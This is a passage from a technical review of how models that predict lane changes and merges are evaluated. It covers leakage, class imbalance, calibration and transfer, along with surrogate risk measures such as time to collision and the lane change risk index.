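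Under the last definition, a model can be credited with predicting a lane change that is already visible. The transformer study also draws the time of each prediction evenly from the four seconds before the crossing. For the invented car, half of those examples would show a lane change already under way, so the study's 85.4% accuracy on German data covers both predicting lane changes and detecting ones that have begun.

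Manzour and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference point affects a model's score. Their causal model had a macro F1 of 96.3% in the last second before the car reached the lane marking. When they moved the reference point back to the moment before any sideways motion developed and retrained the model, its macro F1 in the last second before that point was 78.5%. Leaving out sideways speed and acceleration lowered this only to 78.1%.

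The score also fell only slightly with the horizon, from 78.0% between four and five seconds ahead to 71.6% between seven and eight. A model that does almost as well seven seconds ahead as one second ahead has probably learned to recognise situations in which drivers tend to leave their lane, such as closing on a slow lorry, but not to predict when they will do so. That is a serious limitation for merging, because nearly every driver on an auxiliary lane will leave it, so the main thing to predict is when.

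### Errors in the recordings

NGSIM became the standard dataset for traffic research. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, note that a growing minority of researchers had found unrealistic relationships in it. NGSIM's Interstate 80 data came from seven cameras on the roof of a 30-storey building, and the NGSIM team joined their views assuming that each began exactly where the last ended. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, tracked the vehicles again within each view. Almost all neighbouring views overlapped by a few pixels, which caused systematic errors in speed and acceleration at the six boundaries between views. Some views also had the wrong scale.

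An overlap maps the same piece of road twice, so a car seems to jump forward when it passes from one view to the next. If the overlap were 1 metre and an analyst averaged speeds over one second, the car would appear to travel 1 m/s too fast for about a second, with false acceleration before and false braking after. Edara and colleagues smoothed the speeds with a moving average, which spreads the jump over more frames without removing it. The lead vehicle and the merging vehicle rarely cross a boundary at the same moment, so the error affects their relative speed, the input with the largest weight in the Bayes classifier.

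At ten frames a second, random position errors of only 0.1 metres also cause errors of about 1.4 m/s in a speed calculated from two successive positions and about 24 m/s² in an acceleration calculated from three. The lecture slides *NGSIM Data Error Analysis and Reconstruction* cite an analysis by Punzo, Borzacchiello and Ciuffo in which 4.0% to 12.4% of pairs of leading and following vehicles had physically impossible spacing. An evaluator can count such pairs in any dataset and plot errors against position along the road to see whether they cluster at camera boundaries.

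Coifman and Li's new trajectories for the first 15 minutes of the Interstate 80 recording cover a 14% longer distance and 23% more vehicles than the originals. If a vehicle is missing from the target lane, the two short gaps on either side of it become one long gap, and a driver who sensibly waited seems to have rejected it. Edara and colleagues tested their classifiers on the Interstate 80 data, so rerunning them on the corrected trajectories would show how many of the tree's 112 errors, for example, came from errors in the data.

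Drones recorded highD and exiD from directly overhead, so vehicles did not hide one another, and position errors are below 0.1 metres. But an automated vehicle on a ramp never has a view that good, and highD was recorded on sunny days. Datasets recorded by sensor-equipped cars are more realistic because they contain only the vehicles that the car's sensors could detect. Where the car was driving itself, they also show how people reacted to it. Most of the driving is on city streets, however, so motorway merges are scarce. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, list two of these datasets, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and Argoverse, among the major benchmarks.

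### Seconds from the same driver

Data leakage occurs when training gives a model information that it would not have in use. In trajectory data, this usually happens because one driver supplies several examples. In the US-101 data, each merging driver supplied about 2.2 moments on average. If Edara and colleagues held back a random 20% of the moments, then for a held-back moment from a driver with three, there was a 96% chance that at least one of the other two was in the training data. Moments one second apart are similar, so a nearest-neighbour method benefits directly when one of the neighbours is the same car.

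A score inflated by leakage drops when the classifier is tested on different drivers. The decision tree's score dropped by about five points on Interstate 80, which may be due to leakage or to the change of road. The Bayes classifier's score did not drop, so leakage probably had little effect on it. The headline figures of 94.3% and 79.3% come from Interstate 80, so leakage does not affect them.

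*Protocol before progress* (2026) demonstrates this more clearly with models that predict the routes of vessels. When the validation data contained only ships that were absent from training, a model that used absolute positions reached its lowest error after 14 passes through the data and then got worse. When the training and validation data could include windows from the same voyages, its error kept falling until the 29th pass, because memorising routes now reduced it. Models that used only motion relative to the vessel gained little from the shared voyages. On a ramp, the closest equivalent to absolute position is distance along the lane. The tree learned a threshold of 138.7 metres for this distance, which is specific to one lane in Los Angeles.

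How much a score is worth depends on how the researchers divided the data.

| Researchers divided the data by | What training and test data can still share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moment | The same driver, a second apart | Edara and colleagues, if the draw was random |
| Recording | The same road and its habits | Manzour and colleagues |
| Road | The country and the recording method | *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction*; Shi and colleagues |
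| Country | The recording method | Cross-tests in the transformer study |

Shi and colleagues kept three of the seven German interchanges for the final test, but took the validation data, which they used to choose settings, from 20% of the samples at the other four. This is a smaller leak, because the test interchanges stayed separate. The settings may suit those four interchanges too well, but that would lower the test score rather than raise it.

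Random splits are also common in the car industry. One engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) recalled pooling images from several vehicles and randomly assigning 70% to training and 30% to validation. Leakage also occurs when training and test data share locations. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two widely used driving datasets have this overlap, and that programs that draw road maps scored significantly lower once researchers separated the locations.

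An evaluator who has the data but does not know how it was split can test for leakage by adding more on purpose. In the image-recognition tests of *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), moving test data into a clean training set in two steps raised the F1 score by more than 12% each time. When the split already leaked, further leakage never raised the score by more than 5%. A small increase is therefore a warning sign, though the 5% limit would need checking on trajectories before being used there.

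### Rare lane changes

Suppose a driver changes lane once every 500 seconds, and a classifier detects 95% of lane changes and gives a false alarm in 0.5% of the seconds without one. In 500 seconds it gives on average 0.95 correct alarms and 499 × 0.005 ≈ 2.5 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms are correct.

The real rate on straight motorways is higher. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* reports a ratio of 250:1:1 between highD moments followed by no lane change, a left change and a right change within one second. Two moments in 252 therefore fall in the last second before a lane change, or one lane change per 126 seconds of driving. The ratio at three seconds, 80:1:1, gives about the same rate. The table shows how reliable the same classifier's alarms are at each rate.

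| Traffic | Share of seconds just before a lane change | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration, one change in 500 s | 0.2% | 28% |
| highD, one change in 126 s | 0.8% | 60% |
| Auxiliary lane on Interstate 80 | 31% | 99% |

The rarity of lane changes is therefore mainly a problem for a car predicting what its neighbours on the main carriageway will do. It is much less of a problem on an auxiliary lane, where nearly every vehicle is about to change lanes.

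Real classifiers can have false-alarm rates far above 0.5%. The combined classifier of Edara and colleagues found 79.3% of the merges but gave false alarms at 5.7% of the moments when the driver waited. If its error rates stayed the same at highD's lower rate of lane changes, only about 10% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 86% on Interstate 80.

This is often hard to see in test results, because researchers even out the classes. Manzour and colleagues tested on 50,000 examples of each of the three classes, so lane changes made up two thirds of the test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary driving. A macro F1 from such a test is useful for comparing models but does not predict how many alarms will be false on the road. An uneven mix can be artificial too. The ratios for exiD, from 8:1:1 to 2:1:1, would imply that every vehicle changes lanes at least once every five seconds.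 At that rate, a car crossing one of those sites in 14 seconds at 30 m/s would change lanes almost three times, so the researchers probably oversampled moments near lane changes.

### Ten seconds of decisions

An automated vehicle on an auxiliary lane has to decide again and again. If errors in successive seconds were independent, a false-merge rate of 5.7% would make the chance of at least one false merge during a ten-second wait

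1 − 0.943¹⁰ = 44%

The classifier's successive answers are not independent. The gap, the speeds and the driver are nearly the same a second later, so the classifier will probably repeat its answer, whether right or wrong. If its answer never changed during a wait, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance would be 5.7% however long the wait lasted. The true figure lies between that and the one calculated by assuming independence. Waits on Interstate 80 were also short, averaging 2.2 non-merges per merge, for which the independent calculation gives 12%. Long waits happen when a driver keeps refusing gaps, so they may well contain a higher proportion of difficult moments.

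Counting drivers instead of seconds gives the share of waiting drivers who received at least one false merge. Dependence between moments widens the margin of error. With 459 independent moments, the 95% interval around 5.7% runs from about 3.5% to 8%. If the moments carried only as much information as 150 independent ones, it would run from 2% to over 9%. Recorded traffic does not react to the classifier, so finding out what follows a false merge takes a closed-loop test, in which the traffic does react.

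A designer can reduce isolated errors by letting the evidence accumulate. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* does this with a recursive Bayesian filter, which combines the previous probability with the new observation:

new probability ∝ (likelihood of the observation) × (probability expected from the previous step)

Suppose a vehicle can have only two intentions, changing lane or keeping it, and the probability of a change is 10%. From one step to the next, 1% of lane keepers decide to change and 2% of changers give up. Before the new observation, the probability of a change is then 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.7%. An observation that is five times as likely from a changer as from a lane keeper raises it to 37%, and a second one raises it to 75%. If the second observation instead points just as strongly the other way, the probability falls back to 11%, so a single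 stray reading does not change the prediction.

The filter assumes that, given the intention, each observation is independent evidence, which its designers acknowledge is only approximately true. At 25 frames a second, successive frames are nearly identical. If an observation that favours a lane change by a factor of just 1.2 were counted 25 times, the combined factor would reach 95 after one second. The resulting prediction is stable but far too confident.

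### Probabilities that match frequencies

A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. To calculate the usual measure, the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bands by probability, finds the gap between the average predicted probability and the actual share of events in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. Suppose a model predicts a merge with 90% probability in 60 cases, of which 48 are merges, and with 60% probability in 40 cases, of which 26 are. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

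A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's score by a constant before the logit formula turns it into a probability. A score of 2.2 gives a probability of 90%, and dividing it by 2 gives 1.1, or 75%. The order of the predictions stays the same, so accuracy does not change. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* cites a driving model by Ozkan and colleagues whose calibration error fell from 0.043 to 0.038 with this method. The gain is small, and calibration error can be low even when a model's probabilities for rare events are badly wrong. If a model is perfectly calibrated for the 99% of moments that are plain lane keeping, and for the other 1% predicts a lane change with 90% probability when the true figure is 30%, its calibration error is only 0.006. An evaluator should therefore calculate the error separately for the moments when the model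 predicts a lane change.

Oversampling, a standard way to handle rare classes, makes a model's probabilities less accurate. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* adds synthetic lane changes to highD, which changes the ratio of classes from 250:1:1 to 29:1:1. A model trained on that mix overstates the odds of a lane change by a factor of about 8.6, so it reports a true probability of 10% as 49%. The researchers also adjust the thresholds for predicting "left" or "right", which can correct the predicted classes but doesn't change the probabilities.

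A cost ratio sets the intended threshold only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. A ratio of 5, for example, puts the threshold at 83%. If drivers merge only 70% of the time when the model gives that probability, the threshold corresponds to a ratio of 2.3. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities describe only what drivers did, not whether the gap was safe.

### Another road, another country

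The transformer study trained one model on exiD and another on a similar drone dataset from Hong Kong, then tested each model on both datasets. It mirrored the Hong Kong data because traffic there drives on the left.

| Trained on | Accuracy in Germany | Accuracy in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Hong Kong | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Both | 86.3% | 76.0% |

The abstract of *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* attributes the fall in accuracy from 85.4% to 71.9% to testing on another population. Most of the fall occurs because the Hong Kong data are harder for every model, including the one trained there. When models are compared on the same test data, the loss from training in the other country is 3.5 points on the German data and 3.7 on the Hong Kong data. Limiting both datasets to speeds between 20 and 30 m/s changed these losses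 to 7.4 and 0.8 points, about the same on average, so different speeds do not seem to explain them. Part of the loss may come from testing on different roads rather than in a different country, because the researchers split each dataset 80/20 and do not mention separating the data by road. They also excluded all vehicles on ramps, so the results cover lane changes on the main carriageway but not merges from an auxiliary lane.

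*Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* reports a much larger loss of accuracy. When a model trained on NGSIM was applied to a Chinese motorway merge, its average position error was 4.12 metres one second ahead and 10.78 metres three seconds ahead. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² for one second ends up only 1 metre from where it would have been at constant speed. The model therefore did worse than assuming constant speed, which points to a mismatch in coordinates or scale more than to Chinese driving habits. After further training on about 729 vehicles from another Chinese site, the errors fell to 0.87 and 2.52 metres.

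Drivers also have to change lane when a crash blocks their lane. In *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026), an existing LSTM-based model's error in predicting five seconds ahead rose 14.2% at a second site, from 0.80 to 0.92 metres, and 20.8% in another city. The study's own model was 2% to 8% worse at the second site than at the first. These losses are moderate and probably closer to what a designer should expect when the recording method stays the same.

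However, a locally trained model is not always better. *Beyond Features* (2025) trained a path predictor on recordings from Stuttgart and on a smaller set from Sunnyvale, California. The Stuttgart model did better than the Sunnyvale model even in Sunnyvale, and training on both sets gave the best results in each place. A fair transfer test therefore needs equal amounts of training data, as in the German–Hong Kong comparison.

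### Missing and noisy inputs

Researchers often test robustness by adding random errors to clean recordings, which can reverse the ranking of the models. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (2021) compares an LSTM that predicts a driver's path directly with a method that works out which path a driver with plausible goals would plan. On familiar data, the LSTM's average error was 0.36 metres and the planning method's was 0.82. With random noise in the inputs, the LSTM's error rose to 7.09 metres and the planning method's to 1.04. A program that switched between them according to how well each had predicted the last 30 steps had an error of 0.29 metres on familiar data and 0.90 with noise, lower than either method alone.

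The type of noise matters as much as the amount. *Mind the Noise* (2026) gives the position of each surrounding vehicle an error with a standard deviation of 0.001 times its distance, or 5 centimetres at 50 metres. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) applies a similar rule to heading, in radians. If the factor is again 0.001, the heading error at 50 metres has a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees. At 25 m/s, an error of that size looks like a sideways speed of 1.25 m/s, more than that of the invented lane change above. Such noise hides real sideways speed, on which many lane-change predictors depend. This is consistent with the results of *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026), where adding noise to the test inputs from NGSIM and highD made predictions of lane changes deteriorate faster than predictions of lane keeping.

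Sensors also lose vehicles altogether. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* simulates this by deleting neighbours from highD, either at random in each frame or in bursts that last one second on average. Random deletion is too easy a test because, at 25 frames a second, a program can usually fill a missing frame from one that is 0.04 seconds old. It can't do this when a lorry has hidden the lag vehicle for a second or more. Some programs enter the same default value for a neighbour they cannot detect as for an empty space, so a merging vehicle's program would treat a lane with a hidden lag vehicle as free. An evaluator should therefore delete the lag vehicle specifically and check whether the classifier starts to return "merge".

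*Online and Predictive Warning System for Forced Lane Changes using Risk Maps* (2023) reports that, in tests with real cameras and satellite positioning, ordinary position noise did not change the system's advice on when to change lane. The largest errors arose when the system assigned a vehicle to the wrong lane. The paper adds hysteresis, which requires more evidence to change an output than to keep it, but this slows the system's reaction to real changes in traffic.

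### Whether the model uses the right cues

In the causal graph of Manzour and colleagues, a critical time to collision raised the probability of a lane change by 0.451. Replacing it with a random variable reduced the effect to almost zero. The estimate was 0.455 when they added a randomly generated extra cause and 0.445 when they used only 80% of the data, so the effect is not an accident of the sample.

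None of the three checks can detect a real cause that is missing from the data. The extra cause is random, so it is unrelated to traffic, whereas an exit just beyond the camera's view would influence both where drivers slow down and which way they move. highD could have this problem because, as Wang and Gao point out, its recordings do not show the road upstream and downstream. A model trained on data recorded next to such an exit could attribute lane changes to gaps and speeds when drivers made them to leave the motorway, and still pass all three checks. Scoring the two directions of travel separately is a better test for this problem, since an exit on one carriageway would affect only that direction.

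With or without a causal graph, an evaluator can also change one input to a finished classifier and see whether its output changes. For a merge classifier, the obvious test is to raise the lag vehicle's closing speed from 1 to 10 m/s while keeping the lag gap at 5 metres. The US-101 tree would fail this test because its path for the car in the opening example ignores the lag vehicle's speed.

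## Predicting how risky a lane change will be

Edara and colleagues trained the US-101 tree to predict what drivers do. Its predictions don't show how dangerous a merge would be, because drivers sometimes enter gaps that are far too small and refuse safe ones.

Crashes are too rare to provide the many examples of dangerous merges needed to train a predictor. The 100-Car study used instrumented cars to record about 2 million miles of everyday driving in the United States, but Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, obtained only 180 usable sequences from its crashes and near-crashes. Most researchers therefore use surrogate safety measures, such as time to collision, which estimate danger from the positions and speeds of vehicles that did not crash.

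### Four measures of the same gap

Suppose a car merges at 10 m/s and the lag vehicle is 12 metres behind it, travelling at 14 m/s. The gap closes at 4 m/s, so the time to collision is 12/4 = 3.0 seconds.

The required deceleration is the gentlest braking with which the lag driver can avoid a collision. As *Modelling and Mitigating Secondary Crash Risk for Serial Tunnels on Freeway* explains, it assumes that the vehicle in front keeps its speed and direction. The lag driver has to lose 4 m/s. At a constant deceleration d this takes 4/d seconds, during which the lag vehicle is on average 2 m/s faster than the car and so gains 8/d metres. Setting this equal to the 12-metre gap gives d = 0.67 m/s². The general formula is

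required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

This is very gentle braking, but the formula assumes that the driver reacts at once. If the driver takes one second to react, 8 metres are left and the required deceleration is 1.0 m/s². If the driver takes two seconds, it is 2.0 m/s².

Post-encroachment time is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot on the road and the other reaching it. The lag vehicle will take 12/14 = 0.86 seconds to reach the point where the car's rear bumper is now. Analysts measure post-encroachment time after the event, so it can't serve as a warning, but they can forecast it by assuming both vehicles keep their speeds and paths. This forecast is called time advantage.

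Distance-based measures ask what would happen if the vehicle in front braked as hard as it could. *Risky Driver Recognition with Class Imbalance Data and Automated Machine Learning Framework* uses this one:

margin = (v_lead² − v_follow²)/(2μg) + gap − τ·v_follow

Here μ is the friction between tyre and road, set to 0.7, g is 9.8 m/s² and τ is the follower's reaction time. A negative margin means the follower would hit the vehicle in front. With a reaction time of one second, the margin in the example is −7 + 12 − 14 = −9 metres.

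The table compares this situation with another, in which the lag vehicle is only 2 metres behind but both vehicles travel at 10 m/s.

| Measure | 12 m behind, closing at 4 m/s | 2 m behind, equal speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 3.0 s | infinite |
| Required deceleration | 0.67 m/s² | 0 |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.86 s | 0.2 s |
| Stopping margin | −9 m | −8 m |

The second situation is perfectly safe according to time to collision and required deceleration, though few drivers would want to be in it. The measures also differ widely in the opening example, where the lag vehicle is 5 metres behind and closing at 1 m/s. Its required deceleration is 0.1 m/s², whereas the car-following formula in MOBIL made the lag driver brake at 25 m/s². The first figure is the least braking that prevents contact, while the second is the braking of a simulated driver trying to restore a normal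 following distance immediately.

Classifying a lane change as dangerous requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold is partly arbitrary. In *Analysis of mandatory and discretionary lane change behaviors for heavy trucks* (2017), the time to collision with a vehicle in one position near the truck was under 2 seconds in 8.9% of mandatory changes and under 3 seconds in 16.3%. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 seconds would nearly double the number of changes classed as dangerous. *Crash Risk Prediction Modeling Based on the Traffic Conflict Technique* derives its thresholds for motorway merging areas from human judgement. Observers pick out the serious conflicts, and the threshold is set at the time to collision that 85% of these do not exceed, so it misses the other 15%.

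Time to collision also does not measure how severe the collision would be. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* compares lane changes at a merging section in Nanjing, filmed by drone on working mornings for a year. A two-dimensional time to collision, which also accounts for sideways movement, fell below 1 second in 16% of lane changes around a crashed vehicle, 6% of mandatory changes from the merging lane and 4% of discretionary ones. But drivers going round a crash began their lane changes at 1.3 m/s on average, about walking pace, and most contacts at that speed would only dent a car.

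### When the gap is not closing

When a following vehicle is no faster than its leader, including when their speeds are equal, time to collision is infinite and required deceleration is zero. Laughter (2026) calls this the blind region of time to collision in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*. Laughter analysed 745,540 moments of car-following on a Chinese expressway where vehicles merge and weave, and 51% of them were in this region.

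Laughter's own measure assumes that the leader brakes at 6 m/s² while the follower keeps its current acceleration for one second and then brakes equally hard. The risk score is the share of the gap that this would use up, from 0 to 1. In the example with a 2-metre gap, the lag vehicle would close the gap in √(2 × 2/6) ≈ 0.8 seconds and hit the merging car at a closing speed of about 5 m/s, before its driver started to brake.

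In the blind region, the score was above zero in 98.8% of moments and predicted a collision in 7.6%. The 98.8% is less informative than it looks, because when both vehicles have the same speed and neither is accelerating, the score is the reaction time divided by the time gap between them, which is always above zero. The time gap alone would therefore also have given a value above zero in much of the blind region.

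Laughter adds the follower's acceleration, and a simulation supports including it. With gaps of 12 to 20 metres and a leader braking at 6 m/s², the share of simulated followers who hit the leader rose from 22% to 60% as their initial acceleration increased. These collision rates depend on the choice of simulated drivers. A trial run with the simulator's standard drivers produced no collisions because they keep very long gaps, so Laughter added more aggressive drivers.

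The results also depend on the assumed braking and reaction time. Across 27 combinations, between 0.3% and 66.4% of moments were safe by time to collision but a collision by Laughter's measure. Laughter's measure describes how exposed a follower would be if the leader braked hard, which leaders rarely do. It covers only vehicles in the same lane, so it applies to a merge only once the car has moved over.

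### One index for a whole lane change

A merging car can collide with the vehicles ahead and behind, both in its own lane and in the target lane, and the danger changes during the manoeuvre. Park, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a lane change risk index using vehicle trajectory data*, combined these dangers into one number, the lane change risk index. It starts from the stopping distance index, which *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes as a yes-or-no version of the stopping margin above. For each neighbouring vehicle, Park and colleagues also consider how long the merging car is exposed to a possible crash and how severe the crash would be. They combine the results in a fault tree, which calculates the probability of an unwanted event from the events that could cause it.

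An invented example shows the arithmetic in its simplest form. A lane change takes 5 seconds, and for 2 of them the lag vehicle could not stop in time if the merging car braked hard. The exposure is 2/5 = 0.4. If the severity on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5, the risk from the lag vehicle is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Suppose the risks from the lead vehicle in the target lane and from the vehicles ahead and behind in the old lane are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Any one of the four conflicts is enough to spoil the manoeuvre, so the index is

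1 − (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.26

The formula assumes that the four conflicts are independent, but they all depend on the merging car's speed. If they always occurred together, the combined risk would be only 0.20. The index is therefore useful for ranking lane changes, but a value of 0.26 doesn't mean a 26% chance of a crash.

Park and colleagues applied the index to drone recordings of a motorway, comparing compulsory lane changes at a work zone with discretionary ones on an ordinary section. In *Real-Time Lane Change Risk Estimation Using Extended Lane Change Risk Index*, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2026) developed a real-time version and tested it mainly on simulated scenarios. They found that very high relative speeds could make this version less accurate. This is a problem for merging, because a car entering a fast lane from a slow ramp creates such speeds.

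The index also omits vehicles further away. *Interaction-aware Lane-Changing Early Warning System in Congested Traffic* (2025) attributed 56.2% of the risks around lane-changing vehicles to adjacent vehicles, 36.7% to interactions further ahead and 7.1% to interactions among the vehicles behind. Interactions further ahead can reach the merging car as a chain of braking.

### Learning the level of risk

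Machine learning enters when a designer wants to predict one of these measures before the lane change happens. Chen, Shi and Wong (2019), in *Key feature selection and risk prediction for lane-changing behaviors*, set out a procedure that many later studies resemble. They used NGSIM recordings and proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They computed a crash potential index, which measures how often the required deceleration exceeds the braking that the vehicle can achieve, and used a fault tree to combine the results for the surrounding cars.
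2. They sorted the lane changes into risk levels with k-means clustering, which forms groups so that each value is close to the average of its group.
3. Since risky lane changes were rare, they added synthetic ones by interpolating between real examples and removed ambiguous examples near the boundary between levels.
4. They trained a random forest to predict the risk level from the movements of the lane-changing car and its neighbours, and to pick out the most useful inputs.

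In their analysis, the following car in the target lane was the most dangerous neighbour and the following car in the old lane was the least dangerous. One input that mattered was the interaction between the accelerations of the two cars in the target lane, which neither the US-101 tree nor the Bayes classifier used.

The clustering step makes the risk levels relative to the other lane changes in the data. If the lane changes on one road have crash potentials of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40, grouping them into three clusters would label the last one "high". On a safer road where the worst value was 0.04, the same procedure would label that one "high". A classifier trained on the safer road would then warn about manoeuvres that count as harmless on the other.

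*Intent-Conditioned Diffusion Trajectory Prediction for Proactive Lane-Change Risk Assessment* (2026) predicts the lane change risk index itself. A diffusion model generates several plausible paths for the lane-changing vehicle, each by refining random noise step by step. The method treats the four neighbours' speeds as constant, runs many random trials in which the follower's reaction time and braking vary, and combines the risks into the index.

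In the first example, the lag vehicle is 12 metres behind and closes at 4 m/s. If its driver brakes at 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 2 metres of that gap to stop closing. The other 10 metres give the driver 2.5 seconds to react, and a slower reaction causes a collision. If 3% of the reaction times sampled in the trials are longer than 2.5 seconds, the estimated risk is 3%. The estimate depends heavily on the slowest few per cent of drivers, and recordings of ordinary traffic contain the least information about them.

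### When the label is a formula

A model that predicts risk levels with 95% accuracy may have learned nothing about crashes. If a researcher labels a moment "dangerous" when the time to collision is under 3 seconds and gives the classifier the gap and the closing speed, the classifier only has to learn to divide the gap by the closing speed to be perfectly accurate. It would also reproduce every fault of the formula. For example, it would rate a lag vehicle 2 metres behind at equal speed as safe, and that rating would be counted as correct.

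Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) created a large collection of such labels in *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations*. They extracted 31,398 "high-risk" events from 20 public datasets, including highD and the Interstate 80 recording from NGSIM. A moment first has to be among the top 10% of its dataset on a formula for driver risk, and then has to involve braking or acceleration beyond 3 m/s², or a quick lane change, that makes the situation more dangerous. The 1,036 "extreme" events have a time to collision under 2 seconds or predicted paths that overlap within 2 seconds. The 10% filter keeps the same share of every dataset, however calm the traffic was. The collection is useful for finding unusual scenes, but a model that predicts the labels from speeds and distances mostly reconstructs the filters.

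Predicting a label several seconds ahead is harder because the model has to forecast how the vehicles will move, but the circularity remains. *Intent-Conditioned Diffusion Trajectory Prediction for Proactive Lane-Change Risk Assessment* compares its forecasts with the same index calculated from the vehicles' actual movements. Close agreement shows that the predicted paths were good, but even a perfect forecast would repeat any errors in the index, such as ranking a dangerous merge below a harmless one.

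Laughter's main test of the value of acceleration has this problem too. For similar gaps and speeds, the risk score rose from 0.54 to 0.91 as acceleration increased. Since acceleration is part of the score's formula, the score was almost certain to rise. The simulated collisions are better evidence because the simulator determined the outcome independently of the score.

A designer can detect circularity by using the label's formula as a baseline, applied to the inputs the model has when it makes its prediction. If a random forest hardly beats this baseline, it adds little. Researchers need an outcome that does not come from the formula, such as a crash or an expert's judgement of the video, to test whether the formula measures danger.

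### Risk fields

A risk field gives every point around a vehicle a danger value, as a weather map gives every place a temperature. Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving*, use two fields together. With a shape parameter of 1, their static field is

risk = ε · exp(−(Δx²/ξ_x² + Δy²/ξ_y²))

Δx and Δy are the distances to the other vehicle along and across the road, ε is the field's maximum strength, and ξ_x and ξ_y determine how far it extends in each direction. With illustrative values of 10 metres for ξ_x, 2 metres for ξ_y and 1 for ε, the risk is 0.009 when the other vehicle is 12 metres behind in a lane 3.6 metres to the side. Once the merging car has moved into that lane, Δy is zero and the risk is 0.24, about 25 times as high. If the other vehicle is 2 metres behind, the risk is 0.96, although time to collision is infinite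 when both vehicles travel at the same speed.

The dynamic field multiplies a similar expression by a factor that marks the areas in front of a faster vehicle and behind a slower one as dangerous. This factor depends only on which vehicle is faster, so it is the same for a lag vehicle closing at 1 m/s as for one closing at 10 m/s. When the lag vehicle and the merging car have the same speed, the factor is close to zero, and only the static field reflects the danger.

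Risk fields suit planning because a program can compare the risk along many possible paths. Some fields multiply the probability of a collision by the energy of the expected impact, which gives their values a physical meaning and would distinguish a slow dent from a severe crash. Tian and colleagues used their field to train a driving program, which they tested in simulation. A field with poorly chosen widths can still produce a program that drives well in simulation, so the test is little evidence that the field's values match real danger.

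### From near misses to crash probabilities

Extreme value theory tries to estimate how often crashes happen from traffic in which none occurred. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. For lane changes, the analyst records the shortest time to collision in each manoeuvre and puts a minus sign in front of it, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash corresponds to zero. The analyst then fits the generalised extreme value distribution, under which

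P(crash) = 1 − exp(−[1 + ξ(0 − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

where μ is the location of the typical worst moment, σ the spread and ξ the shape of the tail. (This ξ has nothing to do with the widths of a risk field.) Suppose μ is −3 seconds and σ is 0.8 seconds. The estimate then depends enormously on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Estimated crash probability per lane change |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1 in 250 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,000 |
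| −0.25 | 1 in 65,000 |
| −0.30 | zero |

With a few hundred lane changes, an error of 0.05 in the shape parameter is normal, so the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Collecting more data or pooling data from similar places reduces this uncertainty. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) fits such a model to a whole road corridor and lets its parameters vary between groups.

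The method has the same faults as the measure it starts from. Laughter points out that states the measure does not count as conflicts are left out of the tail that the distribution describes. If every dangerous merge in a recording had a short gap and equal speeds, a time-to-collision analysis would find almost no risk. Extreme value theory also assumes that crashes are an extension of near misses. That is plausible for a driver who misjudges a gap, but less so for one who never saw the lag vehicle.

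An analyst can test an estimate by comparing it with police crash records for the same stretch of road. This checks the total number of crashes, but not whether the model identified the right merges as dangerous.

### Learning what normal spacing looks like

*Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed thresholds with a learned model of how much space drivers normally leave. A neural network takes the speeds, directions and sizes of two vehicles and predicts a lognormal distribution of the distance between them, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve. The risk score depends on how unusually small the actual distance is.

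If the median distance in a given situation is 20 metres and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.5, a distance of 12 metres is about one standard deviation below the median on the log scale, and 85% of drivers would leave more room. Only about two drivers in a million would leave 2 metres or less, so the score at that distance is high even when the gap is not closing.

Extreme value reasoning measures how rare an encounter is from the share p of comparable encounters that are tighter. The chance that none of n comparable encounters is tighter is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 50% at 69 encounters for p = 1% and at about 690 for p = 0.1%. An alarm set to one level of rarity can therefore work both on a quiet motorway and in a jam, whereas a fixed limit of 3 seconds would suit only one of them.

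A risk measure learned from ordinary driving can underrate danger, because normal behaviour can be dangerous. If drivers merging in a jam typically leave 4 metres, 2 metres no longer counts as extreme, since 8% of them would leave even less. Li and colleagues make the same objection and add that an unusual situation may be harmless. Such a measure still judges a lane change by how well it agrees with what drivers did, though it uses the distance they kept instead of the moment they merged.

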